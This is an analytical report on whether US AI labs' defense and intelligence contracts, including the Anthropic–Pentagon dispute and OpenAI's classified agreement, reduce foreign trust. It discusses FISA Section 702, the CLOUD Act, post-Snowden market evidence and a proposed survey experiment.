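# Does military and intelligence work cost AI labs the trust of foreign users, governments and scientists?

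## What work do AI labs do for the US military and intelligence agencies?

AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The four most relevant to this report are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. More than a billion people use these products, many of them outside the United States. All four have also taken on defense work, which means supplying models, staff or services to armed forces or intelligence agencies. The term covers anything from office software to targeting and cyber operations.

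AI labs' defense work and their business abroad may interfere with each other. A user in Brazil or a ministry in Berlin that trusts a lab is willing to depend on it, even though the lab could harm them and they cannot fully check its conduct. If defense work reduces that willingness, and people abroad use, buy or cooperate less as a result, the loss is a trust cost. This is hard to measure because the same people have other reasons for distrust, including US export controls, US foreign policy and the labs' own statements about China. Any estimate has to start with what the labs do for the US government and how much of that work is publicly documented.

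### From bans to contracts

OpenAI's terms of service prohibited "military and warfare" uses until 2024. A year later, Google dropped a similar pledge to keep its AI out of surveillance and technologies meant mainly to injure people. The Intercept reported both changes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026.

Anthropic was early to this market, despite its reputation for caution. American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the most detailed public account of the company's government business. Since March 2025 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users.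 Anthropic gave the Pentagon a looser usage policy than it gives commercial customers. By January 2026 that policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These are Anthropic's red lines, uses that a lab refuses to allow even to a government customer.

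The surveillance red line protects Americans but not people in other countries. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing either red line. The court treated it as undisputed that the limits are purely contractual, and that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded all four labs contracts worth up to $200 million each to build "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task in several steps instead of just answering a question. Officials did not specify the missions, according to Albon (2025) in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Even the full $200 million is small for companies of this size, and a modest loss of foreign business could outweigh it. Less than a year later, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at nearly $1 trillion.

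The contracts were not public until The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of them through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Besides licensing software, the labs agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. The Pentagon may brief them on its missions and the threats it faces. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real-world scenarios. Google also agreed to brief officials on how US adversaries use AI.

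Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and armed conflict, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The documents support her account of close collaboration but are vaguer about its purpose. They list "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems" as areas of work, and the government redacted its descriptions of the items it added later.

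### The break between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute began in the fall of 2025 over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal generative AI portal. Officials told Anthropic it had to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses" if it wanted to supply the portal. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two red lines. Starting in December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

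Amodei argued, partly on technical grounds, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to do either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the two sides disagreed mostly about who should decide how the military uses AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth believed no supplier should be able to veto military operations, and on January 9, 2026 he ordered "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

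A few days before that order, on January 3, US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Journalists reported that Anthropic afterwards raised concerns about its technology's role in the raid with Palantir, the defense contractor whose software included Claude. Anthropic put those reports into the court record, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael similarly said in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about the technology's use during an operation. It is undisputed that Amodei then told the Pentagon Anthropic had no objection. In an April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), three appeals judges wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with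 various military operations". But the claim that the Maduro raid was one of them rests on press reports.

The end of the negotiations took just over a week:

- **February 24.** Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also raised the Defense Production Act, under which the government might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.
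- **February 26.** Amodei refused in public. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, issued a day later, repeated that the company supported every lawful national security use apart from the two exceptions.
- **February 27.** President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
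- **March 3 and 4.** Hegseth signed the formal designation, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

A supply-chain risk designation restricts the use of a supplier that the government considers a security danger. The US government had used such labels against foreign firms, but never against an American AI lab. The formal designation was much narrower than the one in Hegseth's post. Anthropic's chief executive told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that it covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

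OpenAI took the opportunity to sign an agreement for classified networks, dated February 27, which its chief executive Sam Altman called "definitely rushed". A consumer boycott of ChatGPT followed. This is the only classified deal whose contract has been even partly published. Under it, OpenAI embeds engineers with the military, and they can go to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. OpenAI says the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Outsiders cannot confirm how those limits are enforced, because the government redacted the whole section on system oversight. Amodei, who is not a neutral judge, called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

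Two of the released documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to make its model refuse military requests less often. Both parties told The Intercept that these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such provision. Google and xAI also reached agreements for classified networks. The government has not released those contracts, so any limits in them are unknown.

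### Iran and the National Security Agency

American forces kept using Claude after the president told them to stop, which the six-month phase-out allowed. In March the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had used it in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". The military has publicly confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News. The claim that Claude was used to identify targets comes from the *Journal*, and no published contract confirms or refutes it.

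Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know. This is probably true, since Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon does with Claude, but it offers little reassurance to people who might be hit by such a strike.

While one part of the government was removing Anthropic, others were working more closely with it. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, which uses its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and it later gave government partners access. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency (NSA), a part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications, had begun deploying Mythos. Anthropic engineers reportedly work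 on site at the agency to support cyber operations. In its own court evidence, Anthropic described only access for government partners and frequent contact with several agencies about how to use the model. The claims about the NSA, including the engineers' work there, come from press reports.

The NSA connection may matter more to people abroad than anything the Pentagon does on GenAI.mil, because spying on foreigners is the NSA's job and neither of Anthropic's red lines forbids it.

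### Two court rulings and a lost customer

On March 9, Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. The results conflict because of how Congress defined the risk.

The older law, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. Lin ruled on August 27, 2026 that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for publicly criticizing officials. She struck down this designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

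The newer law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had said it has no remote kill switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent, Bot Mutiny reports, that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

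The majority treats a company's continuing control over its model's behavior as a security risk to a customer who depends on that model, no matter how good the company's intentions are. A foreign ministry could apply the same reasoning to any American lab.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic, but the broader bans are not in force.

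Anthropic has lost the business in any case. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. The work on Maven, the Palantir system that the military uses to analyze intelligence data, had moved months earlier, and its users now have ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said they liked ChatGPT better than Claude, though he had a reason to say so. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). It is not clear whether that includes Mythos at the NSA.

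Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's IPO prospectus warns investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation. These losses would result from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so they are not evidence that working for the Pentagon reduces trust.

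The other three labs have filled the gap. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The portal had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to the headline of Nextgov/FCW's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026).

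### Who depends on these labs from abroad

Ordinary users are the largest group. They give the labs private conversations, work documents and medical questions. Those who live abroad and are neither US citizens nor permanent residents have less protection under US surveillance law than Americans do. Users can usually switch to another product, which makes their trust the easiest to lose and to observe.

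Governments have more to lose and move more slowly. A state that runs its tax office or hospitals on an American model needs the model to keep working during a dispute with Washington, and it needs to know that its data goes nowhere else. Fortune reported that in June 2026 Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. That was a trade restriction, not defense work, but a government whose staff suddenly lost access may not care about the difference.

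Researchers outside the United States depend on the labs for access to models, and some for funding, jobs or co-authors. They take a moral risk, since their work may end up in a weapon or a surveillance system, and a professional risk if a partnership becomes an embarrassment at home.

Officials who work on AI safety, at government testing institutes and in international talks, need the labs to hand over models before release and to be candid about what those models can do. If they come to see a lab as an arm of the US military, they have reason to doubt its warnings about dangerous AI, and officials in Beijing may suspect that a proposal for joint safety rules is meant to slow China down.

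## How could defense work make people abroad trust a lab less?

Foreign users can depend on a lab without trusting it. A hospital may run its appointments on an American model because nothing else works as well, and still distrust the company that makes it. A lab could therefore lose a lot of trust abroad without losing customers, at least until a decent substitute appears.

Trust here means a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*). People often cooperate without trust, because someone will punish cheating or because they have no alternative. Predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss always "shoots the messenger", employees can predict the reaction, but they won't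 trust the boss with bad news. Likewise, a foreign ministry could plan around a lab that always put the US government first, but the ministry would be unwise to confide in that lab.

Trustworthiness is a quality of the party you might trust, while trust is what you do about it. Mayer and colleagues break perceived trustworthiness into three parts:

- **Ability** is skill in a particular area. A lab can be excellent at writing software and poor at guarding secrets.
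- **Benevolence** is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- **Integrity** is sticking to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

These can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. Colquitt and Rodell used the same distinction in *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness* to study how employees see their supervisors. The original model also concerns two people in an organization, so it is an imperfect fit for a company and the population of a foreign country. Benevolence fits least well, since a company has no personal attachment to its users. It is better understood here as the weight a lab gives to the interests of people abroad.

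Defense work can make a lab seem more capable but less benevolent. If the Pentagon runs a lab's model on classified networks, a foreign buyer may reasonably conclude that the model is capable and fairly secure. The buyer may also conclude that the lab has committed itself to another country's armed forces. If a survey's only question is "How much do you trust this company?", these two effects could cancel out and the survey would show no change.

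How defense work affects a lab's perceived integrity depends on the lab and on who is judging. OpenAI and Google dropped earlier limits on military work, which looks inconsistent even to people who have nothing against armies. Anthropic kept to its red lines despite considerable harm to itself, but its red line on surveillance protects only Americans. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before the parties have much evidence of each other's goodwill. Most users abroad never get past that stage with an AI lab, because they know it only from its product and the news.

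### US law reaches user data with or without a contract

The most direct worry is that American agencies can read what foreigners type into a chatbot. They can under some conditions, whether or not the lab works for the military.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies target non-US persons they reasonably believe are abroad, without a separate court order for each one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification, with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. A special court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The government can then direct communications providers to help. A provider can challenge a directive in that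 court, but if it loses and still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection continues. The court had approved a new certification in March, and existing orders remain valid until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Congress is now debating renewal. Civil liberties groups most want a warrant requirement for searching Americans' communications in the collected data, but that would not help foreign users. They would benefit more if Congress did not renew the law, because the government would then generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

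These duties apply to a company because it is a communications provider within reach of US courts, whether or not it has a defense contract. According to the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, Yahoo refused to obey a directive in 2008, during a similar gap between two surveillance laws, and the court ruled that the directive was still valid. AI labs are in the same position. Anthropic tells users in its report on government requests that the government can use FISA to demand data, including content.

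The CLOUD Act is a separate law from 2018, and people often confuse the two. The legal scholars Swire and Daskal explain in their guide that it covers only criminal investigations, not intelligence. To get the content of someone's messages, prosecutors need a warrant from an independent judge, who must find probable cause that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. The law's reach alarms foreigners because a provider under US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" even if the server is in Frankfurt. The law does not apply to a European company that operates only outside the United States.

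French politicians have questioned American companies under oath about US government access to French data. On June 10, 2025, a Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent, according to PPC Land. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened, heise online's *Not sovereign* reports. Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, was more reassuring at a hearing in May 2026. She said that the CLOUD Act does not allow bulk access and that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). She described the CLOUD Act fairly, but her opening statement left out Section 702, under which no judge approves individual targets.

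The known number of government requests to AI labs is small. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content and 620 for other data in the first half of 2026. These figures probably exclude intelligence requests, since OpenAI left FISA demands and national security letters out of the main table in its report for the second half of 2025. So we can learn little from them about the surveillance that most concerns people abroad.

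Defense work could still make this fear worse, because a provider has some choice about how hard to fight a government demand. If a lab reportedly has engineers working at the NSA, foreign users might doubt that it would contest a demand from the agency, as Yahoo did. The suspicion is plausible, but I know of no case that confirms it.

Only the extra suspicion that defense work creates would count as lost trust here. Someone who distrusts OpenAI purely because of Section 702 would distrust an American lab that did no defense work just as much.

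### Protections that stop at Americans

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon explicitly distinguishes Americans from everyone else. Critics had complained that the original version left room for mass domestic surveillance, and within days the two sides agreed to add new language, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that, consistent with applicable laws, the Pentagon must not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals." The new language also records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of such people, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

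The protection covers only intentional, domestic surveillance of Americans and lawful permanent residents. It doesn't cover a Brazilian studying in Boston on a visa, or anyone in Brazil. The reference to applicable laws also leaves room to argue that any lawful surveillance complies. For people abroad, the main limit in the published text is that intelligence work must follow existing law and Pentagon directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose", which spying abroad has anyway.

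Another assurance may help foreigners more. OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement. But the contract language OpenAI published does not include this promise, and a new agreement could end it. The Intercept reported in March that the company's muddled statements that week had only raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted.

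*What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*, by the British-based campaign group Privacy International, accuses the labs of treating non-American users as "acceptable collateral". The group argues that everyone would think it a ridiculous business decision if a consumer company's privacy policy said it would not protect foreigners. It asks why the same distinction should be acceptable in a military contract, where the consequences could include being targeted by a weapon.

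The comparison is effective, but it conflates a privacy policy, which governs the data users give a lab, with the Pentagon clause, which governs how the military uses the lab's model on data from elsewhere. The clause doesn't give the military access to anyone's ChatGPT history, including a German user's. It does show whose interests the lab chose to defend when it had some bargaining power, and that is relevant to the lab's benevolence.

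The distinction between Americans and foreigners would also be hard to enforce technically. Privacy International quotes Amodei's point that a model lacks information about whether the data it is analyzing is American or foreign. A promise to protect everyone would be simpler for a model to follow, but it would rule out much of what intelligence agencies do, so the Pentagon would be unlikely to sign it.

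### A product used against one's own country

Iranians have a concrete reason for this fear. As the previous section described, US Central Command reportedly used Claude to help identify targets in the bombardment of their country. Press reports also connect Claude to the capture of Venezuela's president. Neither red line would have prevented these uses if humans made the final decisions.

After OpenAI signed its own agreement, TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* reported the complaint that civilians in conflict zones stood to lose most. These civilians may never have used ChatGPT, and closing an account would not reduce their risk, because it comes from the Pentagon's use of the model. This weakens the link between fear and lost business. An Iranian student might detest how Claude was used in the war and still use it for chemistry homework if it were available,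 since the two uses carry quite different risks.

Institutions abroad have a more direct reason for distrust than individual users do. An engineer at a power company who uploads a diagram of the grid has to consider whether the lab, which also works for a foreign military, might one day help somebody attack that grid. For the diagram to be used this way, information would have to pass from the commercial product to the defense customer, and the reports about Iran contain no evidence of that.

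### Whose side the lab would take

A country can worry about a lab's loyalties even if it doesn't expect an attack. Suppose a trade ministry uses an American model to prepare for talks with Washington. It would want to know that the lab would resist US pressure to weaken the model's advice, withdraw the service or pass on the ministry's questions.

OpenAI has been open about its sympathies. It said of its February agreement that "we want the people defending the United States to have the best tools." Its later National Security Principles describe more broadly what OpenAI thinks "democratic societies" should be able to do with AI. That wording might reassure a ministry in Canada more than one in Vietnam, and a government that expects a dispute with Washington may not find either statement reassuring.

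Help that a lab chooses to give its government is better evidence of its loyalties than help it is ordered to give. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Anthropic was under orders, so its compliance was better evidence of American power than of its own preferences. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement was voluntary, so it reveals more about the company's loyalties, although a lab can want to equip its country's army without wanting to harm foreign customers.

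Anthropic refused a direct demand from the defense secretary and then sued the government, which few suppliers would do. This might somewhat reassure a foreign customer, but Anthropic was defending its own contract terms and has not shown that it would take the same risk for a ministry in another country.

Privacy International suspects that technology companies thought they could be patriotic at home and neutral suppliers everywhere else. This may work for long periods, because most customers' interests never conflict with Washington's. But a buyer has to decide whether to buy before knowing if its own interests will.

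### Objecting to the work itself

Some people would not want to use a lab's products even if they were sure that their own data and country were safe, because they think it is wrong to help select targets or run mass surveillance. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, they find the lab's principles unacceptable, so the lab does not gain their trust by following those principles consistently.

Microsoft partly accepted this kind of objection to its work for Israel's defense ministry, which had used its services to process intercepted communications. According to Privacy International, the company ended parts of the contract on ethical grounds. The case involved a cloud supplier and a non-American military, but it shows that outsiders may object on behalf of people they have never met, and that a supplier can decide the objection has merit.

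Customers can leave a lab on moral grounds while still trusting it in the strict sense. Someone who joined the ChatGPT boycott in March may still have believed that OpenAI would keep their chats private. Americans can object for the same reasons, so this is the least specific to people abroad of the five concerns. If a lab loses the same share of users in the United States as abroad after a Pentagon deal, its problem is with military work in general rather than with foreign trust.

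### Separating defense work from everything else

If trust in American labs fell in Germany next year, defense work would be one possible explanation. Germans might also be reacting to US surveillance law, American foreign policy, export controls, the labs' hostile statements about China, or AI itself, which many people dislike regardless of who makes it. Several of these causes could affect the same person. Four tests help to tell them apart.

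The simplest test is whether distrust grew after people learned of the defense work, as it should have if the work caused it. French senators questioned Microsoft about American access to data a month before the Pentagon awarded the four labs their contracts, so those contracts cannot have started that worry. Dates help less in 2026, because OpenAI's classified deal, the attack on Anthropic and the bombing of Iran came so close together that any of them could have caused a drop in trust that spring.

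Comparing labs partly solves this problem. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all operate under the same surveillance laws and the same president, so these cannot easily explain why one loses more trust than another. But all four have done defense work, so there is no clean American comparison. Anthropic after its expulsion comes closest, but its fight with the Pentagon brought it a lot of publicity, and the labs also differ in what they say about China.

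The same test can compare American companies with foreign ones. France requires SecNumCloud certification for hosting its most sensitive public data, and Google's representative told the National Assembly inquiry that Google could not qualify because it is American by nationality and capital. S3NS, the certified service that runs on Google's technology, belongs to Thales, a French defense company whose largest shareholder is the French state. In this case, France accepted a supplier with military ties but avoided one under foreign control. This is a strong hint that a good part of what looks like distrust of defense work is distrust of American jurisdiction.

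Another test is whether more defense work brings more distrust. A lab that helps choose targets should lose more trust than one that supplies office software, if people abroad know the difference. They may not, because much of the work is classified, and contract values are a poor guide to what people have heard about the work. Famous labs also attract more contracts and more criticism, so labs that do more defense work could be distrusted more even if that work isn't the cause.

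Finally, each fear should be strongest among particular groups of people. The table lists those groups and the other cause of distrust that would be easiest to mistake for each fear.

| Fear or objection | Who should feel it most | Easiest to confuse with |
|---|---|---|
| The state can reach user data | Journalists, lawyers, officials and others with secrets | US surveillance law |
| Protections cover only Americans | Non-US persons who know the contract terms | US surveillance law, which draws the same line |
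| Use against one's own country | People in countries the US has attacked or threatened | US foreign policy |
| The lab sides with Washington | Governments and firms in disputes with the US | Export controls and the labs' statements about China |
| The work is wrong | Opponents of military AI everywhere, Americans included | General dislike of AI |

No single test is decisive, but defense work would be hard to dismiss as a cause if distrust rose after a contract became public, and rose most for the lab that signed it and among the people in the relevant row.

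### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A survey experiment could do better, because the researcher decides who learns what. The researcher could give several thousand people in each of a few countries a short description of an invented AI lab. Each description would randomly present the lab as American or from the respondent's own country, and its largest government customer as the defense ministry or the tax authority of the lab's home country. Everything else would stay the same, including the quality of the product, the rules on government access to data and the availability of the model abroad. The comparison with the tax authority matters because some people may dislike a lab's closeness to any government.

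Respondents then rate the lab's ability, benevolence and integrity, and say whether they would let it handle their medical records. To measure behavior as well as stated opinions, the researchers could also have respondents choose between two assistants to actually use for a month.

Let A<sub>tax</sub> and A<sub>defense</sub> be average trust in the American lab with each customer, and H<sub>tax</sub> and H<sub>defense</sub> the same for the home-country lab. Then:

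- A<sub>tax</sub> − A<sub>defense</sub> is the trust that an American lab loses by working for the military instead of the tax authority.
- H<sub>tax</sub> − H<sub>defense</sub> is the loss for a lab that works for the respondent's own military. Moral objection should show up here as well.
- (A<sub>tax</sub> − A<sub>defense</sub>) − (H<sub>tax</sub> − H<sub>defense</sub>) is the additional loss when the military is a foreign one.

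Further versions could vary the task, from office software to targeting, or promise everyone protection from surveillance instead of only Americans. The second change would test Privacy International's complaint directly.

Researchers would need about 1,570 people for each version in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation at the usual 5% significance level. Estimating the additional loss from a foreign military involves four averages instead of two, so detecting an effect of the same size takes about twice as many people per version.

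Such an experiment measures how people react after being told about defense work. The actual loss of trust also depends on how many people have heard about that work. If the news lowers trust by 0.3 standard deviations but reaches only one person in ten, average trust falls by 0.03, which an ordinary opinion poll would miss.

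## What happened to earlier technology companies with ties to armed forces or spies?

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists classified documents about American surveillance. Some described PRISM, a program through which the agency obtained user data from nine internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. The NSA ran PRISM under Section 702, the surveillance law that now also applies to AI labs. The disclosures gave foreigners much better reasons to distrust American technology companies, which had a lot of foreign business to lose.

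The comparison with AI labs is imperfect. The internet companies did not volunteer for PRISM the way OpenAI volunteered for its Pentagon agreement, and it is unclear how much their executives knew. But PRISM involved customers' own data, which should worry most of them more than a contract to supply software to an army.

### The forecasts

Two months after the first leaks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?* (Castro, 2013). The report estimated that the leaks would cost American cloud computing providers between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. Castro started with forecasts of the cloud market outside the United States, then assumed one share of it for American companies without the leaks and a smaller share with them.

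| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud market outside the US | $75.9bn | $84.8bn | $113.9bn |
| US share without the leaks | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| US share, low estimate of damage | 80% | 73% | 65% |
| US share, high estimate of damage | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Loss, low estimate | $3.8bn | $6.4bn | $11.4bn |
| Loss, high estimate | $3.8bn | $8.5bn | $22.8bn |

Castro's estimate depends on the assumed drop of 10 to 20 percentage points by 2016. He based it on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 10% of non-US respondents said they had cancelled a project with an American provider and 56% said they would be less likely to use one. But a company that cancels one project may keep many others, so cancellations by 10% of respondents don't imply a loss of 10% of the market. Respondents also answered within weeks of the first headlines. Castro acknowledged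 that the data were "still thin".

Forrester, a market research company, replied that the cost could be as high as $180 billion. Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* started from ITIF's $35 billion and added $10 billion for American firms that might avoid American providers in their overseas business. It added another $35 billion in cloud services and about $100 billion in hosting and outsourcing by assuming that customers would also turn against providers in other countries, whose governments spy too. Companies outside the United States would therefore have borne about three-quarters of the loss, although journalists later reported the whole sum as a loss to American companies. Forrester's analyst called the scenario "probably unrealistic", since most businesses valued these services more than they feared spies.

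The analyst was right to doubt the estimate. Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact* later cut it to $47 billion over three years for cloud and outsourcing together. *Impact of NSA Surveillance on US Cloud Providers Not as Bad* (Henderson, 2015) puts the cloud part at just over $500 million, about 2% of ITIF's low estimate.

Forrester surveyed more than 3,000 businesses in the summer of 2014. Among those in Asia-Pacific, Canada, Europe and Latin America, 26% had stopped or reduced their spending on American internet services. Of these, 34% seem to have done so because they feared US surveillance (Henderson's wording is ambiguous), which would be about 9% of the firms in those regions. Others wanted to support domestic businesses or had to follow local data rules. More than half of respondents did not trust American outsourcers with sensitive information, but most of them kept using them and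 encrypted their data.

In 2015, by contrast, Castro and McQuinn of ITIF wrote in *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* that the losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion, but they gave no new total and relied mostly on examples from individual companies. Some of these are convincing. ServInt, a web host in Virginia, saw foreign customers shrink from 60% of its business to nearly 30%, and Cisco's chief executive told investors that the NSA revelations were "a factor in China". Others are weak. The paper cites a $124 million quarterly deficit at Salesforce as a sign of lost sales, but the company's revenue grew by more than a third that quarter. ITIF was also campaigning for surveillance reform, so it had a reason to emphasize the damage.

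### What happened to the market

American companies gained share in the European cloud market, though Castro had expected them to lose some of the foreign market even without Snowden. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 70%, while SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, have 2% each. European providers more than tripled their local cloud revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold.

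Microsoft was the first company to join PRISM, in 2007, so it should have had as much to fear as any other company. But its revenue outside the United States rose from about $37 billion in fiscal 2013 to about $120 billion in fiscal 2024, according to its annual reports.

American companies may still have lost some business because of Snowden's disclosures. Synergy's series starts in 2017, so it would not show a dip in the first three years, and the companies might have grown even faster without the disclosures. But any loss was too small to stop them from taking over the market.

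Some customers did avoid such companies. In June 2021, 68% of British universities used cloud-based email, mostly from Google or Microsoft, compared with 8% in France and 2% in Germany, according to *Heads in the Clouds* (2021). Snowden's disclosures about surveillance may have strengthened the German and French preference for running their own systems, but the study did not test this, and German universities were already used to running their own computing centers.

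Europeans who wanted an alternative also found it hard to build one. The French government put €150 million into two cloud start-ups, Numergy and Cloudwatt. Castro and McQuinn count this among the reactions to American spying, but both companies date from 2012, before the leaks. After the leaks, Cloudwatt joined a "Sovereign Cloud" whose sellers advertised it as resistant to NSA spying. Cloudwatt's owner, Orange, closed it in 2020.

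### Users stayed but became more careful

Company revenue may not show the full effect on ordinary users. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker looked for that effect in Google searches. They collected weekly Google Trends figures for 282 search terms during 2013, in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. The terms came from a Department of Homeland Security watch list, Google's most popular searches of the year, and young volunteers who suggested embarrassing ones. Nearly 6,000 online workers then each rated one term on measures including how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government.

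The analysis compared how searches for sensitive and less sensitive terms changed after June 6, when the PRISM story broke. It adjusted for each term's usual popularity, differences between countries and the time of year. Searches for terms that raters considered risky fell by about two points on Google's index, where the average for all terms was 13. The same test around June 2012 found no significant change, so an ordinary summer dip is an unlikely explanation.

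Marthews and Tucker describe the fall as roughly 10% in their introduction, but two points out of 13 would be about 15%. Neither percentage deserves much weight, because Google's index measures a search's popularity relative to other searches, not the number of searches.

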